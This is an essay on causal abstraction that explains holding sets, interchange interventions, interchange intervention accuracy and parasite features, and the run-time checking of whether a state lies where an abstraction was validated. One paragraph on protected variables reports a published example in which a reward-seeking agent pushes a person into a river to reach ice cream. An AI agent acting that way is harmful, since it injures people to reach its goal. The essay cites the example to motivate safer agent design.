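# Checking at run time whether a new low-level state lies where a causal abstraction was validated

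## Causal abstractions and the states on which they hold

A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that stands in for a more detailed causal model of the same system. Physicists reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas instead of the motions of its molecules, and they can usually work out from these two quantities alone what heating the gas will do. A simple model is useful when it correctly predicts the effects of changing something in the system, but it may do so in some conditions and not in others. So when a person or a planning program relies on the model, there is reason to check whether anyone has tested it in conditions like the present ones.

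Researchers have developed parts of such a check in separate fields: causal abstraction theory, neural network interpretability, runtime monitoring (watching a system while it operates) and world models (learned simulators that predict what a system will do next). No published system appears to combine them.

### Models, states and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of a small logic circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Four inputs, A1 to A4, each take the value 0 or 1. B1 is 1 when A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. B2 compares A3 with A4 in the same way, and the output C is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. Running the model means applying the rules in order, starting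 from the inputs, until every variable has a value. The full list of values is a state of the model. With the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules in place. If B2 is held at 1 in the run above, C changes to 1, and A3 and A4 no longer affect C. A causal model therefore predicts the effects of changes that the system would never make by itself, which a table of past observations does not. Choosing the inputs is also an intervention, since it sets the input variables to fixed values.

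### When one model abstracts another

Suppose a system has two models, a detailed low-level model L and a simpler high-level model H. An abstraction map, τ, turns each state of L into a state of H. Geiger, Harding and Icard pair their seven-variable circuit with a thirteen-variable neural network. Their map copies the four inputs. It sets B1 to 1 if two particular hidden units (internal variables of the network) have equal values, sets B2 the same way using another two, and sets C to 1 if the network's output is zero or less. It ignores the remaining four hidden units, which have no counterpart in the circuit. A companion map, ω, translates interventions. For example, forcing the first two hidden units to unequal values in the network corresponds to setting B1 to 0 in the circuit.

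H is a causal abstraction of L when two routes always lead to the same high-level state. One can intervene on the low-level model, let it run, and abstract the result. Or one can translate the intervention first, perform it on the high-level model, and let that run. As a formula, for every intervention i on an agreed list:

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here Run(L, i) is the state that L reaches under the intervention i. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced this consistency condition for models with random variation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) gives a deterministic version for neural networks, and work such as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still uses the condition as the standard of faithfulness.

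*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) includes a set of allowed interventions in the definition of a causal model, partly because some interventions have no clear meaning at the high level. For example, the ideal gas law ties temperature, pressure and volume together, so it is hard to say what it would mean to change the temperature while holding the other two constant. But this set can also leave out meaningful interventions on which the high-level model fails. The fewer interventions are allowed, the more high-level models satisfy the condition for abstraction, including some that nobody would want to rely on.

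The condition failed in research on cholesterol and heart disease. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to a bad abstraction. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A diet that adds LDL and one that adds HDL can therefore produce the same total but have opposite effects on the heart.

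*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general requirement, which it calls the "abstract invariance condition", that τ must not give two low-level values the same high-level value if their downstream effects differ. For cases that violate the condition, the paper proposes treating the high-level value as a probability distribution over the low-level values that map to it. "Raise total cholesterol" then means "raise it by some random mixture of diets", and the model predicts the effect of the mixture. This is reasonable for population studies but helps much less in predicting what one particular diet will do to one patient.

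The violation would have gone undetected if every diet in every trial had changed LDL and HDL in a fixed proportion. Each total would then have corresponded to exactly one pair of values, so total cholesterol would have appeared to be a valid causal variable.

### Testing an abstraction by swapping values

Nobody can try every intervention on a large neural network, and most arbitrary settings of its internal variables would never occur in operation. Interpretability researchers mostly use interchange interventions instead. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of some internal part. Then they run it on another input, the base, and replace that part's value with the recorded one. They make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare the outputs of the network and the model.

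*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example using addition. The hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the high-level model outputs 6. Replacing its partial sum with the one from the source input (4, 5, 6) changes the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network stores the partial sum at the suspected place, copying the activity there from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 too.

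Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the two models agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, calculate it for a tiny network that computes "p and q". The high-level model stores p in variable V1 and q in variable V2, and outputs True only if both are True. The network has one hidden unit matched to each variable. With 1 for True and 0 for False, the unit for V1 has the value 0.45p + 0.05q and the unit for V2 has the value 0.05p + 0.5q. The network outputs True when their sum exceeds 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

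With the base (False, True) and the source (True, False), swapping V1 makes it True in the high-level model. V2 is already True, so the output is True. In the network, the swapped unit contributes 0.45 and the other unit 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is False. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which gives 32 interchange interventions. The models disagree on 6 of them, so the IIA is 81.25%, even though the network's ordinary accuracy is 100%.

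*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness. IIA is an average over a chosen collection of swaps, and in networks of realistic size researchers can only sample that collection. An IIA of 95% doesn't show whether the failing 5% of swaps are scattered at random or all fall on one kind of input.

There is a good argument for averaging over interventions, weighted by how likely they are. A commenter on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a forum review of this literature, remarks that the concept of temperature doesn't need to work in a room where one half is freezing and the other half is on fire, with the average energy unchanged. But the weights must reflect the conditions in which the model will be used, which may differ from those in which it was tested.

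### A model that passes every test and is wrong

A system with five variables is enough to show the problem. Picture a panel with two switches, X1 and X2. The switch X1 controls a relay X3, the switch X2 controls a relay X4, and the relay X3 turns on a pump, X5. The relay X4 does nothing further. The low-level rules are:

- X3 = X1
- X4 = X2
- X5 = X3

An investigator proposes a high-level chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before it. The abstraction map τ(x1, x2, x3, x4, x5) = (x2, x3, x5) gives the values of Y1, Y2 and Y3, and intervening on X3 corresponds to intervening on Y2. The investigator has picked the wrong switch. The chain makes X2 the cause of the pump's running, but X2 has no effect on the pump.

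Suppose operators have thrown both switches together in every recorded case. The only inputs available for testing are then (0,0) and (1,1).

| Switches (X1, X2) | Intervention | Low-level state (X1 to X5) | After τ | High-level model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0,0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | yes |
| (0,0) | X3 set to 0 | 0,0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | yes |
| (0,0) | X3 set to 1 | 0,0,1,0,1 | 0,1,1 | 0,1,1 | yes |
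| (1,1) | none | 1,1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | yes |
| (1,1) | X3 set to 0 | 1,1,0,1,0 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 | yes |
| (1,1) | X3 set to 1 | 1,1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | yes |
| (1,0) | none | 1,0,1,0,1 | 0,1,1 | 0,0,0 | **no** |
| (0,1) | none | 0,1,0,1,0 | 1,0,0 | 1,1,1 | **no** |

The abstraction passes all six tests on the two familiar inputs, including interventions on the relay as well as passive observation. It fails on (1,0), where X2 is 0 and the high-level model therefore predicts an output of 0, with the pump off. But in the system X1 is 1, so the relay closes and the pump runs.

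Interchange interventions restricted to the same inputs do no better. Each intervention inserts the relay's value from a source input into a base run. The pump then follows the source's X1, while the high-level output follows the source's X2. X1 and X2 are equal in the sources (0,0) and (1,1), so the IIA over the four pairs formed from these inputs is 100%. Over all sixteen pairs formed from the four inputs, it drops to 50%, because every pair whose source is (1,0) or (0,1) fails.

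Setting the relay directly to a chosen value would not expose the mistake, even on the new inputs. With the switches at (1,0) and X3 held at 1, the low-level state maps to (0,1,1), and the high-level model with Y2 held at 1 also gives (0,1,1). The high-level model is correct about everything after the relay. Its error is in the link from switch to relay, which an intervention on the relay cuts.

As in the cholesterol example, the map τ gives the same value to states with different effects. Both (0,0) and (1,0) have the same value of Y1, although one leaves the pump off and the other turns it on, so the abstract invariance condition fails. The condition could not fail on the tested inputs because each value of Y1 corresponded to only one of them.

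If the high-level model is used only when X1 = X2, every prediction it makes is true, and some definitions of abstraction explicitly include such restrictions. But the model is still wrong about how the panel works, even on (0,0) and (1,1), because it has the wrong switch as the cause.

In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues raise the same worry about neural networks, that a causal variable found in a network may exist only on the narrow range of inputs researchers used to find it. They compare this to a child who can tell whether two faces match but fails when the faces are replaced with arrows. At best, the child grasps sameness within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues accept that a system implements a computation when the consistency condition holds (after a suitable recoding of the system's variables), but they do not think this alone justifies predictions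 about behaviour nobody has observed.

### A protected variable and an untried state

The mistake does no harm until somebody wants to throw one switch without the other. Suppose the pump must stay off while an engineer is working on the pipes. X5 is then a protected variable, one that an action or event must not affect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies a related idea to AI agents. It marks parts of the world as "delicate" and designs agents that will not use them as a means to an end. In its example, a person is standing on a short path to some ice cream. An ordinary reward-seeking agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while the redesigned agent goes the long way round.

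To keep a protected variable safe, a planner needs to know which events cannot reach it. It relies on non-influence claims, which state that, according to the high-level model, one variable cannot affect another. *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) made such claims precise by defining X as causally irrelevant to Y in context Z if changing X will not affect Y once Z is held constant. For the panel, the high-level model implies that X1 cannot affect X5 once X2 is held constant, because its prediction for the pump depends on the switches only through X2. This claim is false, since the pump starts when X1 changes from 0 to 1 while X2 is held at 0.

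The tests on the familiar inputs could not have caught this. Testing the claim requires two runs with the same value of X2 and different values of X1, with the relay left free to respond. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) differ in both switches, so repeating them, however many times, would not show whether the pump depends on X1, on X2 or on both.

A planner is considering an action that flips X1 and leaves X2 alone. It predicts that the switches will stand at (1,0), a combination nobody has tried. The high-level model takes its value from X2, so it predicts that the pump will be at 0, and the action appears harmless. With five variables, the planner could apply the low-level rules to the end and see the pump start. In a system with many variables, doing this for every action may take too much computation, which is why the planner has a high-level model.

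A large system hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so a planner that refused to use the high-level model at any state missing from the test records would almost never use it. The planner has to judge whether a perfect record on (0,0) and (1,1) extends to (1,0), and in this case it does not.

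## Stating the set of states for which an abstraction is claimed

The panel's perfect record on two switch settings supports some claim about the panel, but we can check a new state against that claim only once it is spelled out. "The chain Y1 → Y2 → Y3 is a good model of the panel" does not specify which states and interventions it covers, or how large an error would count against it.

### What a claim can restrict

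A claim can restrict the inputs, the internal states or the interventions. For the panel, a restriction on inputs might be "both switches are in the same position". An operator can check this by looking at the switches, but the claim covers only the states that the panel reaches from those inputs in normal operation. If the relay sticks, the panel can have both switches off and the relay on, and the claim doesn't cover that state.

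A restriction on internal states can exclude the case of the stuck relay, for example by requiring that the relay match its switch, but someone must then measure or predict the relay's state as well. In a neural network with thousands of hidden units, this is much more demanding than looking at the input.

Restricting the interventions is the usual choice in causal abstraction theory. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate it with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. People can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the light switch or cover the window. The allowed interventions are therefore to do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both.

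*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes the allowed interventions as the ones "we care about for some reason or other". In one of its examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can air either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. Only interventions on the advertisements are allowed, because it is unclear what forcing voter 3 to vote yes would mean at the high level, where voter 3 doesn't exist. This restriction doesn't matter to a campaign manager choosing advertisements, but a canvasser can't use the high-level model to find the effect of persuading one voter.

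The claim must also specify ω, the map that translates interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues required only that some suitable ω exist. Beckers and Halpern objected that this freedom can hide important differences between two models, so they derived ω from τ. A low-level intervention then corresponds to a high-level one if τ maps the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention exactly onto the high-level states compatible with the high-level one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues keep ω separate from τ, but their definition applies to a particular pair (τ, ω). Either approach prevents an investigator from choosing ω after seeing the results.

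In the panel example, the map τ ignores X1, so the states in which X1 is 1 cover every possible high-level state. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, forcing X1 to 1 therefore translates to doing nothing, so the translation itself includes the earlier false claim of non-influence.

### The holding set

Real abstractions are rarely exact, so the claim needs a tolerance. Beckers and colleagues compare the two routes to a high-level state and measure the distance between their results. They take the largest distance over all allowed interventions and all contexts (settings of the factors outside the model), and call the abstraction approximate to within α if this distance is at most α. That gives one number for the whole model. Applying the same comparison to one state at a time gives a set of states instead, the holding set. A low-level state s belongs to it if, for every allowed intervention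 i:

d( τ(L(s, i)), H(τ(s), ω(i)) ) ≤ ε

Here L(s, i) is the state the low-level model reaches from s under intervention i, and H(τ(s), ω(i)) is the state the high-level model reaches from the matching start τ(s) under the matching intervention ω(i). The distance between two high-level states is d, and ε is the tolerance. For the panel, starting from s means keeping the switch positions in s and recomputing the rest.

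Let d count the high-level variables that differ, and let ε be 0. The holding set then depends heavily on the list of interventions:

| Allowed interventions | Switch settings in the holding set |
|---|---|
| Set X3 | (0,0), (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Do nothing; set X3 | (0,0), (1,1) |
| Do nothing; set X3; set X1 | none |

In the first row, every intervention cuts the faulty link from switch to relay, so the chain's predictions are always correct. In the last row, the chain fails even at (0,0), because setting X1 to 1 there starts the pump, while the chain predicts no change. The planner in the earlier example plans to flip X1 alone. Once that action is included among the interventions, the chain holds at no state, although it passed every test that the investigator ran. A claim meant for a planner must therefore list the actions that the planner will consider.

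The distance should be chosen as carefully as the list. Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher, who may give a variable zero weight if errors in it don't matter for their purpose. Suppose a high-level model has 100 variables, d is the share of them that differ, and ε is 0.05. If the pump started unexpectedly and no other variable differed, the distance would be only 0.01, so the state would still count as part of the holding set. A protected variable should therefore have its own tolerance, which is zero for a pump that must stay off.

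Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average the error over contexts, or over the different low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, so that rare boundary cases like the half-frozen, half-burning room add little to the result. Averaging suits someone who will use the model many times and cares about the total error, but it suits the engineer working on the pipes much less, because a single bad state can cause an injury. It is safer to exclude boundary cases by naming them in the claim, where a runtime check can look for them, than to average over them.

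### Tested, holding, validated and accepted states

The two models determine the holding set, but usually nobody knows it, because finding it would mean trying every allowed intervention at every state. Investigators try the abstraction at the tested states and, based on the results, claim that it holds on a larger validated set. At run time, a check lets through the states in the accepted set, which may differ from the validated set if the check measures the wrong thing or measures it badly.

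Each mismatch between these sets is a different error:

| Mismatch | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Validated but not holding | Overclaim | The claim is false there, and even a perfect check lets the state through |
| Holding but not validated | Underclaim | The planner gives up a model that would have worked |
| Accepted but not validated | False acceptance | The planner uses the model where nobody has vouched for it |
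| Validated but not accepted | False alarm | The planner stops although the claim covers the state |
| Validated, with no tested state near or similar enough | Coverage gap | The claim may be true there, but the tests give little reason to think so |

The accident at (1,0) could have happened in two ways. If the investigators claimed the chain for all switch settings, they claimed too much. Improving the check would not help, but running more tests or narrowing the claim would. If they claimed it only for matching switches but the check reads only X2, the claim was sound and the check failed, so the check needs another sensor.

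A state can also pass every test run on it and still lie outside the holding set. The state with both switches off, described above, did this because nobody had tried setting X1. One failed test is enough to show that a state is outside the set, but we have to test every allowed intervention to show that it is inside.

### States that share a high-level value

Total cholesterol and the panel both violate the abstract invariance condition, which requires that if τ(v1) = τ(v2), then in every context the low-level rules applied to v1 and to v2 give results that τ again maps to the same high-level values. A claim restricted to a set of states needs the condition only for pairs inside that set, so a simple repair is to exclude states until no conflicting pair remains. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim instead keep all the states and weaken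 the prediction. Their running example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to approval of 90% of claims, and plan 2 to approval of only 10%. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, so a high-level model that records only "cheap" or "expensive" treats plans 1 and 2 as the same despite their different approval rates.

In a "projected abstraction", a hidden random variable represents the lost detail. Of the first company's customers, 40% have plan 1 and 10% have plan 2, so a customer of that company with a cheap plan has plan 1 with probability 0.8. The chance of approval is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. At the second company the proportions are reversed, so the chance is 26%.

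This can make a non-influence claim that holds in the detailed model fail in the high-level one. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so it makes no difference once the plan is fixed. In the high-level model, fixing "cheap" still leaves a gap between 74% and 26%, so Xia and Bareinboim add an arrow from company to approval. The arrow is correct, but a planner loses a non-influence claim that it could have used. The percentages also depend on the mix of customers. If the first company started selling mostly plan 2, the 74% would be wrong even though each plan worked as before.

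Excluding plan 2 leaves the narrower claim that every remaining plan, cheap or expensive, leads to 90% approval whichever company sells it. This claim is more useful for safety because, for a protected variable, a firm prediction about fewer states seems better than an average over all of them.

### Which actions count as interventions

Even an exact abstraction can mislead someone who acts on it. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) call a model "interventionally valid" if its predictions come true for every real action that counts as one of its interventions. They show that a τ-abstraction, as defined by Beckers and Halpern, need not preserve this property.

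In their example, a single low-level variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability. The map τ turns these values into two binary digits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The high-level model treats the digits as two independent coin flips. Each allowed intervention sets the low-level variable to one of its four values, which fixes both digits, and the two models agree under all of these interventions. If someone acts to make the second digit 0, the high-level model predicts that the first digit will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the only allowed ways to guarantee that the second digit is 0 are to set the variable to 1, which makes the first digit 0, or to 3, which makes it 1.

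Only interventions on both digits are on the translated list, so the abstraction does not cover changing one digit alone. It would not qualify as a strong abstraction, Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion, which allows every high-level intervention. A planner that finds no arrow between the digits could still wrongly conclude that changing one cannot affect the other. The claim therefore has to include the high-level questions that the abstraction can answer, as well as the low-level interventions that it covers.

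It also has to match real actions with interventions, which Jørgensen and colleagues think leads to an infinite regress. Deciding whether an action carries out a given low-level intervention seems to require a more detailed model, and then another below that. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where an investigator can overwrite an activation and nobody disputes what the intervention was. This exception covers most of the experimental work on causal abstraction in interpretability, but not a planner acting in the physical world, where a person reaching for the first switch might knock the second.

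### Claims that almost any network would satisfy

A claim that an abstraction holds for a restricted set of states is useful only if it describes the set in terms that someone can apply before knowing the outcome. The claim "the abstraction holds wherever it gives the right answer" is uninformative because it is true of every model of every system.

A flexible abstraction map can also make a claim empty, though less obviously. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from the restriction that interpretability researchers use in practice. In an input-restricted abstraction, an intervention may insert only values that the network itself computes, either on some input or under other interventions of the same kind. This rules out arbitrary settings of the hidden units but still allows unnatural states, because it restricts the inserted value and not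 the resulting state. For example, copying the relay's value from a run with both switches on into a run with both off leaves the panel with its relay closed and both switches off, a state that no switch setting produces.

The abstraction may also be "distributed". Before looking for the high-level variables, the investigator recodes each layer of the network with an alignment map, a reversible function of the layer's activations. The high-level variables then correspond to separate parts of the recoded layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

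1. The possible inputs are countable, as with text or digital images.
2. No two inputs give the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

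Much of the argument depends on the second assumption, that the activations identify the input completely. A sufficiently complicated alignment map can therefore compute from them what the algorithm would have computed at each step, whether or not the network does so itself. The spare units carry this information from layer to layer. The third assumption ensures that, after a swap, there is always some setting of the activations that gives the output the algorithm requires, and the map can be built to produce that setting.

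Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the correct continuation is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With non-linear alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models were untrained and could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds. With linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

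In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, the IIA for one of the three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. Still, a high IIA means little unless the investigator also states how complicated τ was allowed to be.

Sutter and colleagues also give the best reply to their own theorem, which shows that a suitable map exists. Finding the map in the proof would take perfect knowledge of the network and its hidden states, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its IIA was low. Yet the 100% on random models also came from held-out test examples. A test on held-out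 data is therefore informative only if the data differ from the training data in the respect that matters. Success on new sentences with familiar names supports a claim about those names, and the validated set should cover only those names until someone has tested others.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear alignment maps is not enough to avoid the problem. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when an investigator shifts the activations along it. A map that combines the two makes the property appear to control the output.

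Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one hidden unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. An alignment map then reads a direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb.

In a made-up example, the idle unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. The base sentence is about a man, with values (−1, −0.5), and the source sentence is about a woman, with values (+1, −0.5). The map treats the sum of the two values as the feature, so the swap replaces the base's sum of −1.5 with the source's sum of 0.5 and keeps the base's difference of −0.5. The resulting values are (0, 0.5). The verb direction has moved from singular to plural, and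 the model now writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the unit that records it is connected to nothing.

Sutter and colleagues also found such parasite features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. One weakness of their definition is that it requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which they concede is hard to define in a deep network. Other researchers, responding to an earlier illusion of this kind, have argued that an intervention is not inherently wrong because it uses directions the network normally ignores.

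The apparent effect is a problem for a planner because it exists only in states created by swapping. In the thought experiment, replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence and running the model normally leaves the verb unchanged. The panel had the same weakness, because setting the relay directly could not show which switch controlled it. If people will use an abstraction to predict the effects of an upstream change, the allowed interventions should include making that change and letting the system run.

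### Plans of several steps

The holding set is defined by comparing one low-level result with one high-level result, but a plan chains several steps. In Rubenstein and colleagues' framework, an abstraction covers a sequence of interventions if the combined intervention is on the list of allowed interventions. For example, it covers removing the first bulb and then the second because the list includes removing both. A planner that chooses among thousands of long sequences cannot list them all, so it needs a condition on single steps.

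Being correct at the starting state is not enough. Suppose the parts of the panel respond with a delay, so that at each step the relay takes X1's previous value and the pump takes the relay's previous value. The high-level chain has the same delays. Everything is initially switched off, and the planner then flips X1 and leaves X2 alone.

| Step | X1, X2, X3, X5 | After τ | High-level prediction |
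|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | 0,0,0 |
| 1 (X1 flipped) | 1,0,0,0 | 0,0,0 | 0,0,0 |
| 2 | 1,0,1,0 | 0,1,0 | 0,0,0 |
| 3 | 1,0,1,1 | 0,1,1 | 0,0,0 |

The prediction for the first step is exactly right. The starting state belongs to the holding set for single steps, even when flipping X1 is on the list. The state after the first step is outside that set, and two steps later the pump is running. The high-level state is 0,0,0 both before and after the flip, so only a check on the low-level state at step 1 can detect that the switches no longer match.

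A planner can rely on the abstraction for a whole plan if the validated set lies inside the holding set and is closed, meaning that every allowed action taken at a state in the set leads to a state in the set. With a tolerance of zero, every step is then correct because the system never leaves the set. If the set is not closed, the planner has to predict the low-level state after each step and check whether it is in the set.

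With a tolerance above zero, errors can also build up, because the high-level model starts each step from its own slightly wrong prediction. If one step of the high-level model multiplies the difference between two states by at most K, the error after n steps is at most ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), provided that the system has stayed in the holding set. Over ten steps, this bound is 10ε if K is 1 and 1,023ε if K is 2. The planner can prevent the build-up by applying τ to the predicted low-level state after every step and restarting the high-level model from the result. But this requires running the low-level model for the whole plan, which the high-level model was meant to avoid.

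Restricting the actions sometimes makes the set closed. If the planner always throws both switches together, the switches always match and the chain stays correct. The alternative is to keep the actions and shrink the set, repeatedly removing every state from which some allowed action leads outside it, until no such state remains. For the panel, with flipping X1 still allowed, the first round removes every state.

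## Finding by experiment where an abstraction holds

We could work out the panel's holding set by hand because the panel has only four switch settings and simple rules. For a neural network, investigators have to map the set by experiment. They choose candidate states, make matching interventions on the low-level and high-level models, record where the results agree, and look for a subset of the candidates with high agreement.

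In most published experiments on neural networks, the candidates are inputs. A network without randomness computes the same hidden values whenever it runs on the same input, so choosing an input also chooses a low-level state. The interventions are usually interchange interventions, which each involve two inputs, so investigators record the results as a graph. Each input is a point, and a line connects two inputs if swapping hidden values between them gives the predicted outputs.

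Suppose an investigator tries all four switch settings of the panel and swaps the relay's value between them. As before, the two models agree after a swap only if the source's switches match.

| Pair of switch settings | Swaps that agree, out of two |
|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1 |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 1 |
| (1,1) and (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1) and (0,1) | 1 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0 |

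Only (0,0) and (1,1) agree in both directions, so the experiment correctly picks out the settings with matching switches. It succeeds because the candidates include mismatched settings, which the earlier tests left out.

### Searching for a perfect subset

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) present an early graph of this kind in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word. Having a pug implies having a dog, but negation reverses the inference, so not having a dog implies not having a pug. Their proposed algorithm works out which of the two words is more specific, stores the answer in a variable, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

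The experimenters considered 36 places in BERT where this variable might be. Testing them all fully would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so they tried a random selection of swaps at each place and chose the most promising one. There they ran about 7 million swaps, covering every pair of the 2,678 examples. They then searched the graph for cliques, which are groups whose members are all directly connected to each other. Within a clique, the network and the algorithm agree on every swap.

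The largest clique that Geiger, Richardson and Potts found had 98 examples, less than 4% of the dataset, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. Larger ones may exist, because the researchers used a quick approximate search, as an exact one is usually too slow on a big graph. They calculated that if a coin flip had decided each line in the graph, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 members would be below one hundred-millionth. That rules out pure noise, but coin flips are a weak comparison, since similar sentences tend to produce similar activations and so to swap successfully with each other. The 98 examples contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (words for narrower categories). The researchers take this as a sign that the subset is meaningful, but it also means that the claim covers a small vocabulary.

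A clique can be perfect for a trivial reason. If the more specific word comes first in every example, the algorithm predicts that no swap will change the answer, so swapping a part of the network that does nothing would also pass the test. The search therefore accepted only cliques in which some swaps changed the answer.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues ran the same search on harder sentences, with quantifiers such as "every" and "no". They sampled 1,000 examples, which gives a million ordered pairs for each place in the network. The subsets where the abstraction held were much larger in BERT, which got 88.5% of test questions right, than in an older kind of network that got 46%. They stated that their account of BERT was valid only on its subset.

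The investigators kept only examples that the network answered correctly, to avoid blaming the high-level model for the network's own mistakes. This is reasonable for explaining how a network performs a task. At run time, however, nobody knows yet whether the network will answer a new input correctly, or therefore whether the input belongs to the population they tested.

A more serious problem with cliques is that two inputs can't be in the same clique if even one swap between them fails. A group of 100 inputs contains 4,950 pairs. Suppose 50 of them fail, about 1%, and no two failing pairs share an input. The search then has to discard one input from each failing pair, which is half of the group, although 99% of the pairs passed. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) judged the earlier evaluation too rigid for this reason in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural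 Networks*.

### Trading coverage against accuracy

Pîslar and colleagues' own method tolerates some failures and uses more than one high-level model. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They then tested whether each layer represented the separate numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the high-level models with a separate number or a partial sum were only partly accurate. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

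A combined model assigns each input to one of several simple models. In one illustration, a network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. Changing Z cannot affect the intermediate sum when the network adds X and Y first, but it can when the network adds Y and Z first. Anyone relying on a non-influence claim like this has to know which group the current input belongs to.

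Inputs that fit none of the simple models go to a trivial model, which maps inputs directly to the answer and makes no claim about the steps between. The combined model's "strength" is the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial model, and its "faithfulness" is its IIA. Sending every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Strength is highest when every input is assigned to one detailed model, but this usually lowers faithfulness.

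To find a good compromise, Pîslar and colleagues draw an evaluation graph for each simple model. A line has weight 1 if both swaps between two inputs agree, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. The IIA of a group is the average weight over all its pairs. For the panel's four settings, the six weights add up to 3, so the IIA is 50%. The inputs are then divided up as follows:

1. For each model, rank the unassigned inputs by how many lines they have.
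2. Go down the ranking and add inputs to a group as long as its IIA stays at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Give the largest group found to its model, and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.
4. When no model can take any more inputs at the threshold, give the rest to the trivial model.

The paper gives a made-up example with eight inputs, two models and an IIA threshold of 40%. The better model's graph has a total weight of 8 over its 28 pairs, which gives an IIA of 29%, so the procedure can't assign all eight inputs to that model. It assigns five, whose IIA is 45%. The other three have no edges between them in the second model's graph, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model.

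The second real task was to evaluate 64 Boolean expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". The best combined model covered 88% of these inputs with 100% faithfulness, while each of its two parts alone covered less than 50%. One part stores whether the first operand has a "not" in front of it, and the other stores that operand's value after moving any outer "not" inside the brackets. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, every model covered all 64 inputs.

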